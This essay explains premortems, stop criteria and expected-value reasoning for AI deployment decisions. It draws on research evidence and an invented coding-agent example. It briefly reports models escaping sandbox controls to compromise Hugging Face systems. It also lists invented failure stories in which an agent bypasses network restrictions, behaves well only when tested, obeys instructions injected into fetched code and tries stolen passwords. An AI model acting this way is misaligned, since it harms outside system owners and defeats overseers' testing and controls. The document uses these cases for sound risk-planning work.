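# Premortems and Stop Criteria for Deciding Whether to Deploy Advanced AI

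## The release decision and the errors it can make

A company with an advanced AI model must decide whether to train it further, let its own staff use it, release it, or hold it back. Premortems, stop criteria and assumption-first testing are three methods for making hard decisions like this one before the pressure to go ahead grows too strong. In a premortem, a team assumes that its plan has already failed, and each member writes down why. A stop criterion is a condition, written in advance, that halts or delays a project if it is met. Assumption-first testing means testing the assumptions a plan depends on early, starting with those most likely to fail relative to the effort of testing them.

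### The go/no-go points

A go/no-go decision is a decision at a set point to proceed, hold or stop. A frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, passes several such points before the public sees it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. During research, the company keeps the model in a sandbox, an environment cut off from outside systems. Once staff use the model, the company tests its alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) and monitors it closely. Once customers use it, the company also has to guard against misuse at scale. Because a company can release a model to selected customers first, in practice there are four decision points: continued training, internal use, limited release and general release.

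The decision to continue training comes up while the model is still learning. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from the rewards its attempts earn. OpenAI had already paused frontier training efforts in August after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, as Heath reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026). Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, delayed the start of its next model's training from November 2026 to January. A company can reverse a training pause by resuming from a saved copy, though it loses time.

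Internal use is harder to take back because the model now acts on real systems, and switching it off doesn't undo what it has already done. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes how models running with reduced safeguards in its cybersecurity tests got around the controls meant to isolate them and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. This damage to an outside company didn't require a release. Anthropic has since added a smaller go/no-go point inside this stage. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Anthropic plans to wait 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier" before using it in research on making later models more capable.

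After a limited release, the company can still cut off the few customers who have access. After a general release, it can withdraw the model from its own servers, but it cannot recall the code that users have installed or the knowledge they have gained. If it has published the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), anyone may hold a copy, and the company can no longer withdraw the model. Theft of the weights has the same effect at any of the four points.

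Most large developers now tie some of these decisions to a frontier safety framework, a published policy on which model capabilities call for which protections. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, says that Anthropic published the first in September 2023, that 11 other companies have followed, and that lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have built on these frameworks. The frameworks usually set capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which the developer must strengthen its protections or halt. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that the model Astra was the first to reach the company's "Critical" level for cyberattack ability, which meant it needed stronger safeguards. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, lists features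 these policies share, including conditions for halting development and set times for testing during training, before deployment and after it.

### Two errors and a simple rule

A company can err by releasing a model that turns out to be dangerous or by holding back one that was safe. *Exploring the determinants of reinvestment decisions*, a psychology paper about when people put more money into a project, describes the same two errors more generally as giving up a successful course too early and persisting too long with a futile one. Without new information, a company can make one error rarer only by making the other more common. For example, a company that released nothing would avoid every dangerous release, but its customers would also get no benefit from the safe models. Holding back a safe model is harder to recognize as an error because it produces no evidence that the model was safe,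 whereas a harmful release produces an incident with a date and victims.

In an invented example, a company has built a coding agent, an AI system that writes and runs software on its own, and has given it network access to fetch code and use online services. Three hundred employees have used it for two months, and the company plans to release it to 20,000 customers in eight weeks. The company defines "harm" as the agent breaking into or damaging, within a year of release, a system whose owner never agreed to its use. The team estimates the probability of harm at 0.5%. The company assigns a value of 1 to releasing a safe agent, a loss of 99 to harm, and a loss of 0.02 to each week of delay.

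Call the benefit B, the loss L and the probability of harm *p*. Release brings B with probability 1 − *p* and costs L with probability *p*, so its expected value is

(1 − *p*)B − *p*L.

Count waiting as zero. Release is then better than waiting when (1 − *p*)B is greater than *p*L. Adding *p*B to both sides gives B > *p*(B + L), and therefore

*p* < B/(B + L).

With B = 1 and L = 99, the limit is 1/100, or 1%. At the invented team's estimate of 0.5%, release has an expected value of 0.995 − 0.495 = 0.5, and the company should go ahead. At 2%, the value is 0.98 − 1.98 = −1, and it should hold. The limit depends only on the ratio of loss to benefit. With B still at 1, a loss of 9 would give a limit of 10%, and a loss of 999 a limit of 0.1%. An engineer who is 95% sure that the agent is safe has given a reason to hold it back, because a 5% risk is above the 1% limit. The decision here depends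 on whether the risk is closer to 0.5% or 2%, and few people can tell those apart by intuition.

### What the rule leaves out

Assigning waiting a value of zero ignores what the company could learn during the delay. Suppose a test could show with certainty whether the invented agent will cause harm. The company would then release the agent only if it was safe, for an expected value of 0.995, against 0.5 for releasing at once. The test is therefore worth 0.495, which equals *p*L, the expected loss it removes. If each week of delay loses 0.02, the company could wait almost 25 weeks for the result and still come out ahead, even though under the simple rule it would release this agent today. Real tests are less certain and so worth less, and a test is worth nothing if no result would change the decision. Still, the value of learning explains why "hold and find out" can be the best choice even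 when the risk looks acceptable. A limited release is one way to find out, though it still exposes some people to the risk, fewer than a full release would.

Then there is the matter of whose loss L is. The owners of a system that the agent breaks into have no seat at the meeting. If the invented company expects to bear only a tenth of the loss itself, its private L is 9.9 and its private limit rises to about 9%. At a 2% risk it would then expect to gain 0.78 from a release that costs everyone together 1. (The benefit has the same problem in reverse, since customers gain from a good product more than they pay for it.)

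Rivals also change the calculation. If waiting lets a less careful company take the lead, waiting does some harm, W, and the limit becomes (B + W)/(B + L), which is 2% for W = 1. Anthropic made an argument of this form in February 2026, when it dropped its commitment to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place. Williams and Freund accept that the problem is real. They also think that keeping the commitment but adding an escape clause for such cases would create a perverse incentive, because a company could then gain by arguing that its own release adds little risk. Every competitor can make the same argument about the others. A company can also easily inflate W by counting its own lost sales, because from the inside they can look like the danger that a reckless leader poses to everyone.

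Anthropic's six-week delay gives some idea of how much a company gives up by waiting. In a passage from *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which StanislavKrym quotes in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He says that no incident prompted the delay and that the company wanted better security for its weights and better alignment. In the same essay, he calls a halt to AI development as a whole infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might develop advanced AI first. So even a company that takes the argument about rivals seriously decided that it could wait some weeks.

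### Why the people deciding lean towards release

Whoever estimates *p* and acts on the estimate often built the model. Overconfidence tends to lower the estimate, because people who overrate their own skill will probably overrate their safeguards too. If the limit is 1%, a modest error, such as estimating a 2% risk at 0.5%, is enough to change the decision from no to yes.

Groups can make this worse by keeping quiet. An engineer with a doubt may say nothing because everyone else seems sure or the launch date is already public, and that silence makes the next person's doubt seem more unusual. Anthropic's framework gives staff an anonymous channel for reporting possible violations, which would be of little use if people always spoke up.

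Escalation of commitment means continuing with a failing plan because people have already invested in it or are responsible for it. The psychologist Barry Staw ran the classic experiment in 1976 with 240 students at the University of Illinois. Each played a financial officer of an imaginary company. Some chose which of two divisions should receive $10 million, while others learned that a colleague had chosen. All then saw five years of results, good or bad for the chosen division, and divided another $20 million between the two. Students gave the chosen division the most when they had picked it themselves and it had done badly.

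That result has not held up well. Dhanda, Ziano and colleagues (2025), in *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment*, repeated the experiment with 400 people recruited online. People did give more to a division they had picked than to one somebody else had picked. But they gave less after bad results, whereas Staw had found that they gave more, and being responsible for the first choice had no additional effect when the results were bad. After bad results, people gave an average of $8.41 million of the $20 million to a division they had picked and $6.99 million to one somebody else had picked, so even the responsible group put most of the money elsewhere. Białek and colleagues (2021), in *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection*, found no escalation among 365 participants, who invested more in the more promising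 projects. The remaining evidence shows a modest attachment to one's own choices, in experiments with imaginary money. It would be a mistake to assume that a release team will keep funding a failing project just because it is responsible for it.

There is better evidence that stopping damages a person's reputation. In *Staying the Course* (2021), Dorison, Umphres and Lerner described a chief executive who has finished 90% of a product when a competitor launches a better one. Readers rated the executive who carried on as having more integrity than the one who stopped, though not as clearly more able. In a second experiment, with 602 people, observers entrusted 29% more money to a player who had chosen to carry on. In a third, people who had carried on later returned 15% more money to their partners, so some of that trust was deserved. Being watched made no detectable difference to whether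 people carried on, so they were not doing it simply to impress observers.

If observers see carrying on as keeping one's word, then a manager who has promised in writing to stop a release under certain conditions might be able to stop and still be seen as keeping their word. Dorison and colleagues did not test this, but they conclude that organisations need a setting in which people can back out without losing standing.

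### What "improving the decision" could mean

Four different results could count as an improvement, and evidence for one of them is not evidence for the rest.

- The team finds more risks: it writes down ways the release could fail that it would otherwise have missed.
- The team's confidence becomes better calibrated, so that things to which it gives a 10% chance happen about one time in ten.
- The company stops more often when stopping is right. More stopping by itself would not do, because a method that merely makes people timid swaps one error for the other.
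- Outcomes get better, with less harm from releases and more benefit from safe models.

The hypothetical team could list many new risks and still leave its estimate at 0.5%. It could raise the estimate to 2% and release the agent anyway because customers are waiting. It could also hold the agent back because of a risk that did not exist.

Outcomes matter most and are the hardest to learn from. A company that makes 20 releases, each with an independent 1% chance of serious harm, has an 82% chance of seeing no serious harm at all. At 5% each, five times the limit in the invented example, it still has a 36% chance of seeing none. A company can therefore make bad release decisions for years without any serious harm occurring, so the other three measures are worth having, as long as nobody treats them as measures of outcomes.

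## How to run a premortem on a model release

The psychologist Gary Klein devised the premortem as a counterpart to the postmortem, in which doctors establish why a patient died. In *Performing a Project Premortem* (2007), Klein argues that projects often fail because people who see a weakness keep quiet about it during planning. McDermott, who learned the method from Klein and works at the research organisation MITRE, describes how Klein demonstrated this at a workshop in 2022. Klein gave the audience time to read the agenda and asked for comments, but nobody spoke. When he asked who had silently questioned the agenda, hands quickly went up, including McDermott's.

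In a premortem, people's task is to find fault with the plan, so they earn credit for doing it well. The method also relies on prospective hindsight, which means explaining a future event as if it had already happened.

The fullest instructions come from Savannah River, a US nuclear site whose staff tried the method soon after Klein's article appeared. EFCOG's *Use of Premortem Technique in Risk Identification*, from May 2017, combines a manual with almost eight years of results. (EFCOG is an association of the contractors that run US Department of Energy sites.)

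### Choosing the moment and the people

EFCOG advises holding the session once the team knows its plan well enough to criticise it, but before it commits to steps it cannot undo. People also feel less guilty about naming a risk early in a project, because it sounds less like criticism of a colleague. *Conducting a Pre-Mortem* (Miller and Rosenblum, 2017), which draws on their experience with US defence strategies, places the session between finishing the plan and launching it.

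A single premortem just before public release comes too late for some risks, because staff have already been using the model on real systems. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) advises OpenAI to evaluate the risks of internal deployment before broad internal use, and it makes sense to hold the first premortem then too. A second session, before limited release, can use what the company has learned from its own staff. More sessions may not be worth the time, since people who repeat an exercise too often stop thinking carefully about it.

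Most participants come from the project team, with somebody from each function. At Savannah River these include engineering, construction, nuclear safety, operations and training. The equivalents for a model release are the people who train, test, secure and monitor the model, and those who deal with its customers. EFCOG also suggests a "wild card", an experienced person from outside the project who will challenge the team's assumptions. An outsider needs more explanation and creates a risk of leaks, but has much less at stake in the launch date. An AI company could invite someone who defends another organisation's network and knows what a break-in looks like to the victim.

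Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia (2026), in *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment*, kept their workshops to four to seven people. They reasoned that smaller groups produce less varied ideas and that a few people dominate larger groups while the rest wait to speak. Silent writing makes it harder for a few people to dominate, so a premortem can probably include a few more participants.

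The session opens with a briefing, usually from the project manager. At Savannah River, the briefing covers the first period of operation as well as construction, so the team also considers weaknesses that would appear only in use. The briefing for a model release should likewise cover the model itself, who will get access to it, which tools and permissions it will have, and how the company would shut it off. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) warns that neglecting the deployment context can hide how access and configuration choices affect the risk.

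### Announcing the failure

The leader then tells everyone that the project has failed. At Savannah River, the facilitator describes a future in which costs have run far over budget, lawsuits have been filed, people have lost their jobs, and former teammates avoid eye contact in the street. McDermott suggests a more playful version, in which a crystal ball shows the failure but isn't good enough to show the cause.

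The leader has to choose how severe a failure to announce. Announcing a disaster lets people mention causes that would otherwise seem rude or far-fetched, while a mild failure may produce little more than complaints about schedules and marketing. But if the leader announces the end of civilisation, some people will find it absurd and stop trying, and others will write about causes outside the team's control. For a release decision, a sensible choice is the harm that would make the release a mistake, described as concretely as possible.

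The leader can also choose whether to announce one failure or several. In Klein's version, the leader announces one and leaves the cause open, so people can come up with causes the leader never thought of. Announcing several, such as a break-in by the model, theft of its weights and misuse by a customer, makes the group less likely to spend the whole session on one kind of harm. The drawback is that the leader has already thought of all of them. A team with enough time can start with an open round and then ask about any kind of harm that nobody mentioned.

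A premortem in this form considers the error of releasing a dangerous model but not the error of holding back a safe one. Miller and Rosenblum warn that participants may water down a plan or drag out the process in a futile effort to minimise all risk. A short extra round can correct for this. The leader announces that the company held the model back for a year and that it would have been safe to release, and everyone writes down why the company waited.

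### Writing, reading out and responding

Everyone now writes down reasons for the failure, silently and alone. Klein allows a few minutes and McDermott two. EFCOG allows up to twenty, but advises moving on when fewer than a fifth of the group are still writing. Two minutes is enough time to list the worries people already had. A model release probably needs longer, because a useful answer describes a chain of events. An answer like "the agent found a password in a customer's files and used it on a supplier's server" gives the team something to test, which "poor security" does not.

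Next, each person reads out one reason that nobody has given yet, and the group keeps taking turns until the lists run out. EFCOG limits each turn to one reason because someone who read out a whole list might leave the next person with nothing to add. Klein has the project manager go first, which presumably shows everyone else that criticism is welcome.

In both procedures, people read out their own reasons, so everyone knows who raised what. In one of Klein's examples, a team was preparing software for military planners, and a member who had said nothing during a long kickoff meeting pointed out that one algorithm would take hours to run on the laptops used in the field. The developers turned out to have a shortcut they had been reluctant to mention, and the team adopted it. If he had raised this in an anonymous note, nobody could have asked him to explain. Still, a junior engineer may not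 want to say aloud that a senior colleague's safeguard doesn't work. The facilitator can instead collect the papers and read them out, and people can claim their own if they want to.

In Klein's version, the project manager reviews the list afterwards and looks for ways to strengthen the plan. At Savannah River, the whole team works out a response to each risk and writes it underneath in another colour. Involving the whole team brings in more expertise and avoids relying on the person most committed to the launch date, but it takes more time, and the people who built a safeguard may argue the risk away. The team can also record the risks in one meeting and work out the responses in another.

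To rank the risks, each participant at Savannah River puts a sticker on each of the three that worry them most. This takes a few minutes and shows which risks worry the group most. The vote count is a poor measure of probability, though, and a risk that only one person understands may get a single vote. The team should ask that person about the risk before dropping it.

The team should keep a written record of a premortem on a release decision, leaving out names if that helps people speak freely. Miller and Rosenblum kept no record and worked quietly in a trusted group. They worried that opponents inside the government would use the results against a strategy ("we found a dozen major problems in no more than an hour") and that word of the session would reach the press or Congress. An AI company has similar reasons for caution, and it can also expect lawyers to ask for the notes after an accident.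 But without notes, nobody can check later whether the company tested what its own staff had warned about. The team also has to turn the stories into tests and stop criteria, which people who weren't in the room may have to apply.

### The Savannah River results

EFCOG collected the results of 39 premortems at the site. Participants identified 1,232 risks, an average of 32 per session, with a range of 11 to 60. An average session took about three hours, including the responses. Sessions on projects, as opposed to uses such as comparing alternatives, averaged 34 risks, or one about every five and a half minutes.

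Nineteen projects went on to grade their risks. Of the risks from the premortems, 19% were either high risks or events beyond the project's control, 41% were moderate and 40% were low. After the premortem, the teams usually brainstormed again, going through the project part by part with checklists. The project registers, the lists of risks for the teams to manage, contained 425 risks. The premortems produced 313 of these (74%), and the later reviews produced the rest. If the 425 belong to the same 19 projects, the premortems supplied about 16 registered risks per project, roughly half the number that an average project session produced.

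These results show that a team can list many risks in half a day. But we can't tell from them whether a premortem finds more risks than another method would, because there was no control group and the premortem always came first. The first method used will find the obvious risks and leave fewer for the next. EFCOG states that other methods find only a fraction as many risks, but it gives no counts for those methods. The later reviews found serious risks in about the same proportion as the premortems did. The people reporting the results also use premortems, and the contact named in the report is the site's risk manager.

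The results also don't cover what happened to the projects, such as whether they had fewer accidents, kept closer to their budgets or stopped when they should have. Miller and Rosenblum's experience has the same limitation. They report that in a couple of dozen reviews of US military concepts between 2002 and 2007, the reviewers always learned something new from the premortem, but they kept no record of what it was, so nobody else can examine it.

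### What is different about an AI release

A construction team can recall many similar projects, but an AI company has few past failures to draw on, and its products keep changing. *RiskLens* (Tang, Zhang and Huang, 2026) classified AI products from a website that lists new launches. Autonomous agents made up 1% of the products collected up to October 2024 and 18% of those added by June 2026. A team releasing an agent in 2026 therefore has to imagine some failures that nobody in the room has seen.

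The victims may also be people who have never dealt with the company. In Klein's examples, the failure is the company's own, as when a chief executive retires and interest wanes, or a team misses a deadline for its business case. An AI team that hears only that "the release has failed" may write about bad press and lost customers. *Farsight* (Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar habit among people building AI applications. One participant began by thinking about "protecting the AI company" and considered the users only after using a tool for imagining harms. The leader can avoid this by naming an outside victim when announcing the failure.

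A model can do damage before its release, as in the Hugging Face break-ins, and the risk can grow during internal use. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) worked through the case of a fictional robotics company that wants an AI agent to write its software. One of the team pointed out that the agent could become more capable in practice as it got to know the code and its reviewers, without any change that would trigger new tests. It therefore helps to ask, for every failure story, when the trouble began and what would have been visible in the logs at the time.

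No list of risks will be complete. *Deployment Corrections* (2023) argues that assessments before release are unlikely to identify all catastrophic risks. In the fictional robotics case, Barrett and colleagues accept that nobody can list everything a coding agent might do, so they rely partly on physical protections in the robots that limit the damage whatever its cause. In a premortem, the team can ask what would limit the harm in each story if the cause were something nobody had thought of.

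### Adding real incidents

Several research groups have built tools that could make up for the shortage of experience. Farsight runs alongside the software people use to write instructions for an AI model. It shows news reports about related AI incidents and uses a language model to suggest uses, affected people and harms. Wang and colleagues tested it with 42 people at Google. Participants listed possible harms of one product unaided, used Farsight, a simpler version of it or a written guide, and then listed harms of a similar product, again unaided. On average, they listed 2.4 more harms after using Farsight, 3 more after using the simpler version, and about the same number after using the written guide. The average ratings of the harms' likelihood and severity did not rise, but the raters agreed with each other too little for those ratings to mean much. The news reports may not have caused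 the increase in harms listed, because participants rated the incident panel lower than the other features and some found its articles irrelevant.

RiskLens, built by Tang and colleagues, helps find relevant incidents. It compares a new product with 2,034 recorded incidents by features such as technology, purpose and scale, and shows the five closest matches. For a digital wallet, it picked a case in which users of a chatbot service could see other people's private conversations. A language model rated its choices more relevant than those of a simple text search in 86% of comparisons, but the same model had supplied the relevance scores used to train the system. Twenty-one people rated their own risk plans higher after using RiskLens, but the study had no control group, so a second attempt without the tool might also have improved the plans.

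*AHA!* (Buçinca, Pham and colleagues, 2023) generates examples of harms instead of looking up incidents. The system combines each affected group with each way the AI could go wrong, then asks crowd workers and a language model to describe what happens next. For five products, it collected descriptions of 4,113 harms. Professionals who reviewed the results found harms they thought they would have missed, but noted that their task had changed from thinking of harms to checking them, which was demanding. Such a list could easily overwhelm a premortem team with only half a day.

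The workshops by Govers and colleagues best indicate when to introduce these aids. Ten teams, some with AI help, listed a product's benefits and risks and ways to reduce the risks. For a companion chatbot, teams with AI help produced 48% more entries, and raters thought them better on most measures. For a system that allocates kidneys, they produced 22% more, with little gain in quality. Participants valued the real incidents because they made the risks concrete, but several wanted to write down their own ideas first, and one said that people became less critical of the AI's suggestions when time was short. The chatbot teams with AI help also ended up less anxious and more willing to recommend the product, which is a drawback in an exercise meant to bring out reasons against a release. A premortem team should therefore write in silence first, look at a few incidents, and then write again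 for a few minutes.

### Putting the premortem in the safety case file

A safety case is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Barrett and colleagues want the person who relies on a safety case to prove that they understand it. One test they propose is a premortem, in which the decision-maker imagines that the decision has proved unsafe six months later and must describe what they misjudged and why. The answer becomes an outline that traces the bad outcome to its causes and connects it to the harms in the safety case. The project group then evaluates the outline, adds anything new to the safety case and keeps the outline for auditors.

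The outline is part of the file, so an auditor can see whether each story received an answer. But the decision-maker writes it alone, so it cannot replace a session in which the whole team speaks up. The project group also evaluates it by consensus, although a premortem is supposed to bring out doubts that a consensus hides. Barrett and colleagues devised the tests, but nobody has taken them yet. Another of their tests is about what would be lost by declining or delaying. In the fictional case, the team member playing the decision-maker admitted to having no grasp of that loss, even though the decision depended on it.

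### Six failure stories for the invented agent

The invented company holds its premortem eight weeks before the planned release of its coding agent. Seven people attend: the release manager, an engineer who trained the agent, a tester, a security engineer, the person who reads the monitoring logs, the head of customer support, and an outsider who runs another company's servers. The manager announces that, within a year of release, the agent has broken into the systems of a hospital that never agreed to its use.

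The session need not delay the release. Even a delay of half a working day would add a loss of only 0.002, a tenth of the 0.02 lost by delaying a week. The expected loss from harm is 0.495, so the session would make up for that delay if it reduced the expected loss from harm by just 0.4%.

After merging duplicates, the team has six stories. Each person has three votes.

| Invented failure story | Votes | What the team does with it |
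|---|---|---|
| A network restriction blocked a task, and the agent got round it through the hospital's server | 6 | Assumption to test: the agent stops and asks when it cannot finish a task within its permissions |
| The agent recognised the company's tests and behaved well only there | 4 | Assumption to test: the agent behaves in tests as it does in real work |
| A code package contained hidden instructions to attack the hospital, and the agent followed them | 4 | Assumption to test: the agent ignores instructions hidden in the material it fetches |
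| During internal use, the agent had already tried stolen passwords on an outside server. Someone found the log a week before launch, and managers called it a fluke | 3 | Candidate stop criterion: a confirmed attempt by the agent to enter an outside system without permission |
| A criminal opened a customer account and used the agent for the break-in | 2 | Change to the plan: new customers get access only to an approved list of sites until the company has checked who they are |
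| The company noticed the break-in quickly but needed three days to cut off every customer's agent | 2 | Change to the plan: build a central switch for network access and rehearse using it before release |

The story about the ignored log came from the person who reads the logs, who admitted checking only a sample. It finished fourth in the vote, but the team can start investigating it that afternoon because it already has two months of records from 300 employees. The team leaves its estimate of harm at 0.5% for now, because six plausible stories are little evidence of how likely any of them is.

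## What premortems have been shown to change

Controlled experiments suggest that a premortem helps people find risks and makes them less confident, but none measured whether it changes a go/no-go decision. Unlike the Savannah River record, these experiments can show whether a premortem works better than another method. However, most are small, and many used students who had no stake in the plan they were judging.

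### The 30% figure

Articles about premortems often cite a 1989 experiment in which Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington asked people to explain a future event. Some people considered that the event might happen, while others imagined that it certainly had. Collins reports in *The premortem* that those who treated the event as certain gave about 30% more reasons for it. The researchers counted the reasons but did not assess how good they were.

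In his 2007 article, Klein wrote that prospective hindsight "increases the ability to correctly identify reasons for future outcomes by 30%", but nobody had checked whether the reasons were correct. Someone who gives 13 reasons instead of 10 may have added three real causes or three irrelevant ones.

The mistake has since spread to guides for people who build AI systems. *A Human-Centered Approach to Interactive Machine Learning* (2019) repeats the claim, including the word "correctly". *A Brief Guide to Designing and Evaluating Human-Centered Interactive Machine Learning* (2022) drops that word but still claims a 30% gain in the ability to identify "the reasons for future outcomes". A company that relied on this figure might believe its premortem had found 30% more of the real risks, but the 1989 experiment does not support that conclusion.

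### Finding better risks

In *How to Catch a Black Swan*, Gallop and colleagues came closer to measuring whether people find the right risks. They randomly assigned 101 experienced managers and engineers to teams of four to six, and trained each team in either the premortem or brainstorming. All the teams studied the same plan to upgrade a torpedo that exploded on contact, by adding a fuse that would set it off near its target. They had 45 minutes to list risks and recommend changes.

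A panel of senior academics scored the results without knowing which method each team had used. A risk counted as a "quality" risk if it scored above 70 for both creativity and plausibility. Collins reports that the premortem teams found significantly more of these and proposed better changes to the plan. Because the scenario came from a real project, the panel could also check which teams had foreseen the rare, serious problems missed in that project, and the premortem teams did better on this measure too.

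This is the best evidence that a premortem helps people find real risks, but it comes from a single scenario. The 101 people worked in teams of four to six, which makes 17 to 25 teams, so only about ten used each method. Gallop also reports that the premortem did better in three of the hypothesis tests, which suggests it had no clear advantage in the others.

Trotman, Simnett and Khalifa (2009), in *Impact of the type of audit team discussions*, compared several ways for audit teams to imagine how a client might be hiding a fraud. Dickinson (2018), in *Team Performance and Reducing Risk*, reports that the study's 111 auditors came from one of the four largest accounting firms, and that a premortem produced more and better ideas than brainstorming. An AI team does much the same thing when it imagines how a criminal might misuse its model. However, the auditors only had to think of possible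 frauds, which is easier than catching real ones.

Brainstorming may be an easy method for premortems to beat, because it doesn't necessarily make people concentrate on failure. A harder test is to compare premortems with worst-case thinking, in which people ask what is the worst that could happen. In one experiment at Michigan Technological University, 72 people used one of these two methods to evaluate their own group's plan for an engineering task. The methods produced different kinds of reasons and solutions, but the numbers of each did not differ significantly. In another experiment, 82 people evaluated a complex and unfamiliar plan, and gave more reasons with the premortem. An AI release is more like the unfamiliar plan, but the experiments also differed in other ways, so unfamiliarity may not explain the results. A company that already reviews worst cases will probably gain less from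 a premortem than one that only brainstorms.

### Losing confidence and getting it back

In *Evaluating the effectiveness of the PreMortem technique on plan confidence*, Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010) asked 178 university students to assess a plan for an outbreak of H1N1 flu. One group did a premortem. Three other groups listed pros and cons, listed only cons, or wrote a critique, and a control group did none of these. Confidence in the plan fell about twice as much after the premortem as after either kind of list. The students then wrote down solutions, and their confidence rose again, most in the premortem group.

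This rise in confidence matters for a release decision because nobody had tested the solutions. An AI team that writes its solutions in the same meeting as its failure stories, as the Savannah River teams did, could regain its confidence because of safeguards that don't exist yet. Something similar may have happened in Govers and colleagues' workshops, where one participant felt more confident afterwards because "engineers and developers are trying hard to mitigate potential risks". A team can guard against this by having each person privately write down an estimate of the risk before anyone proposes a solution. It can then leave new safeguards out of the estimate until someone has tested them.

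Two later sets of experiments also found a fall in confidence. In *Premortem*, Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott asked 53 students to imagine that their university had suffered a possible security breach and given everyone five days to change their email password. The students rated their confidence in the plan's success from 0 to 100. One group then imagined that the plan had failed completely, another imagined that it had succeeded completely, and a third did an unrelated task. Confidence fell more among those who imagined failure than in the other two groups.

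*Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer, 2022) reports four studies with 2,345 participants in all. Participants predicted basketball or fantasy football results, set themselves a health goal, or estimated how many anagrams they would solve. Those asked to imagine an outcome then listed at least two reasons for it. People who imagined a bad outcome were less confident than those who imagined a good one. The difference was less consistent when the comparison was with people who weren't told whether the outcome they imagined was good or bad, or who weren't asked to imagine one. Some of the premortem's apparent effect may therefore come from the comparison group, because imagining success can make people more confident.

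### Why confidence falls

People who consider whether a plan might fail can answer that it probably won't, but if they have to assume that it has failed, they need to find a cause. Veinott and colleagues attribute the fall in confidence to this certainty combined with the focus on reasons for failure. The students who listed only cons also thought about what was wrong with the plan, but they didn't assume that it had failed, and their confidence fell only about half as much. In the password experiment, the students who imagined complete success also treated an outcome as certain, yet their confidence did not differ from the control group's. So certainty seems to strengthen the effect of thinking about failure but not to lower confidence by itself.

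A premortem may also work by giving people permission to disagree. Gallop argues that it lets team members safely criticise one another and question assumptions. *Joy Leads to Overconfidence, and a Simple Countermeasure*, a psychology paper, suggests that a premortem might work both by freeing people's imagination and by making doubts legitimate. If permission to disagree were the main reason, a premortem should have a larger effect in a group than on someone working alone, who has no colleagues to disagree with.

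Keysor and colleagues tested this with another 43 students and found no significant difference in confidence between groups and individuals. But 43 students are too few to rule out a difference, and a student who criticises a university's password plan risks much less than an engineer who criticises a release in front of the release manager. None of these experiments asked people to find fault with a project their jobs depended on, so we can learn little from them about how much a premortem helps a team that is afraid to speak.

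The effect of premortems may also have a less flattering cause, since explaining an outcome tends to make it seem more likely, whether or not it is. Psychologists call this the explanation bias, and *Multiple Explanation* (Hirt and Markman, 1995) reviews the research on it. In a 1977 experiment, people read the case histories of psychiatric patients and explained why a patient might later have done something like committing suicide or contributing to the Peace Corps. They knew the event was hypothetical, but they still came to think the patient was more likely to do it. In another experiment, people who explained why they might succeed at an anagram task became more likely to expect success.

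One theory is that people judge how likely something is by how easily they can think of ways it could happen. After someone has explained a failure, reasons for failure come to mind more easily than reasons for success. *Modular interface for managing cognitive bias in experts* (2022) connects the premortem with hindsight bias, a related error in which people who know an event happened overestimate how likely it was. Under either explanation, a premortem would lower people's confidence even in an excellent plan.

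Hirt and Markman also tested a way to reduce this bias. In three experiments, they asked people to explain one or two hypothetical outcomes and then judge how likely the outcomes were. Explaining a second outcome reduced the bias if that outcome seemed plausible, even when it was not the opposite of the first, because people then thought of further possibilities themselves.

A release team can do the same before estimating the risk. After explaining how the model caused harm, everyone can explain how it ran for a year without causing any, or how the company contained a small incident within an hour. The extra round about holding back a safe model does not serve this purpose, because it has people explain why the company was so cautious, not why the model was safe.

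### When less confidence is better

Lower confidence improves a release decision only if the team was too confident before. Suppose that, in the invented example, a premortem raised every team's risk estimate from 0.5% to 2%, whatever the true risk. The company would then always hold the agent back, because 2% is above the 1% limit. Holding it back would avoid an expected loss of 1 if the true risk were 2%, but would give up an expected gain of 0.5 if the true risk were 0.5%.

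Let *q* be the share of teams that were overconfident, with a true risk of 2%, and assume that the rest were right about the 0.5%. On average, the premortem then helps if

*q* × 1 > (1 − *q*) × 0.5,

which means that *q* must be greater than one third. With these invented numbers, a method that only made people more pessimistic would still be worthwhile if more than a third of teams had underestimated the risk in this way. If fewer had, it would do more harm than good. Miller and Rosenblum make the same point about government strategies when they warn that a very low-risk plan may have little or no upside.

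The experiments with people do not show how often teams are overconfident. The flu and password plans had no known outcome, so we cannot tell whether the students who lost confidence in them were right. Gandhi and colleagues describe their result as a reduction in overconfidence, but they only compared confidence between groups and did not check it against outcomes. So the invented team was right to leave its estimate at 0.5% after the premortem and start testing. Testing can raise the estimate for a dangerous agent and lower it for a safe one, while general pessimism raises the estimate for both.

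### Action, stopping and results

Gandhi and colleagues also found that people who imagined a bad outcome tended to blame things outside their control, such as the weather or bad luck, instead of their own skill or effort. When participants then had a chance to improve their results, for example by doing some research or changing a prediction, those who had done a premortem were no more likely than the others to take it.

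Some of this blame was probably fair, because people who predict basketball results can't influence the games. The participants also worked alone, so no colleague could point out what they might have done differently. Still, an AI team could easily make the same mistake by blaming a break-in only on a criminal customer. The invented team avoided this by restricting new customers' access. Every failure story should end with something the company could have done.

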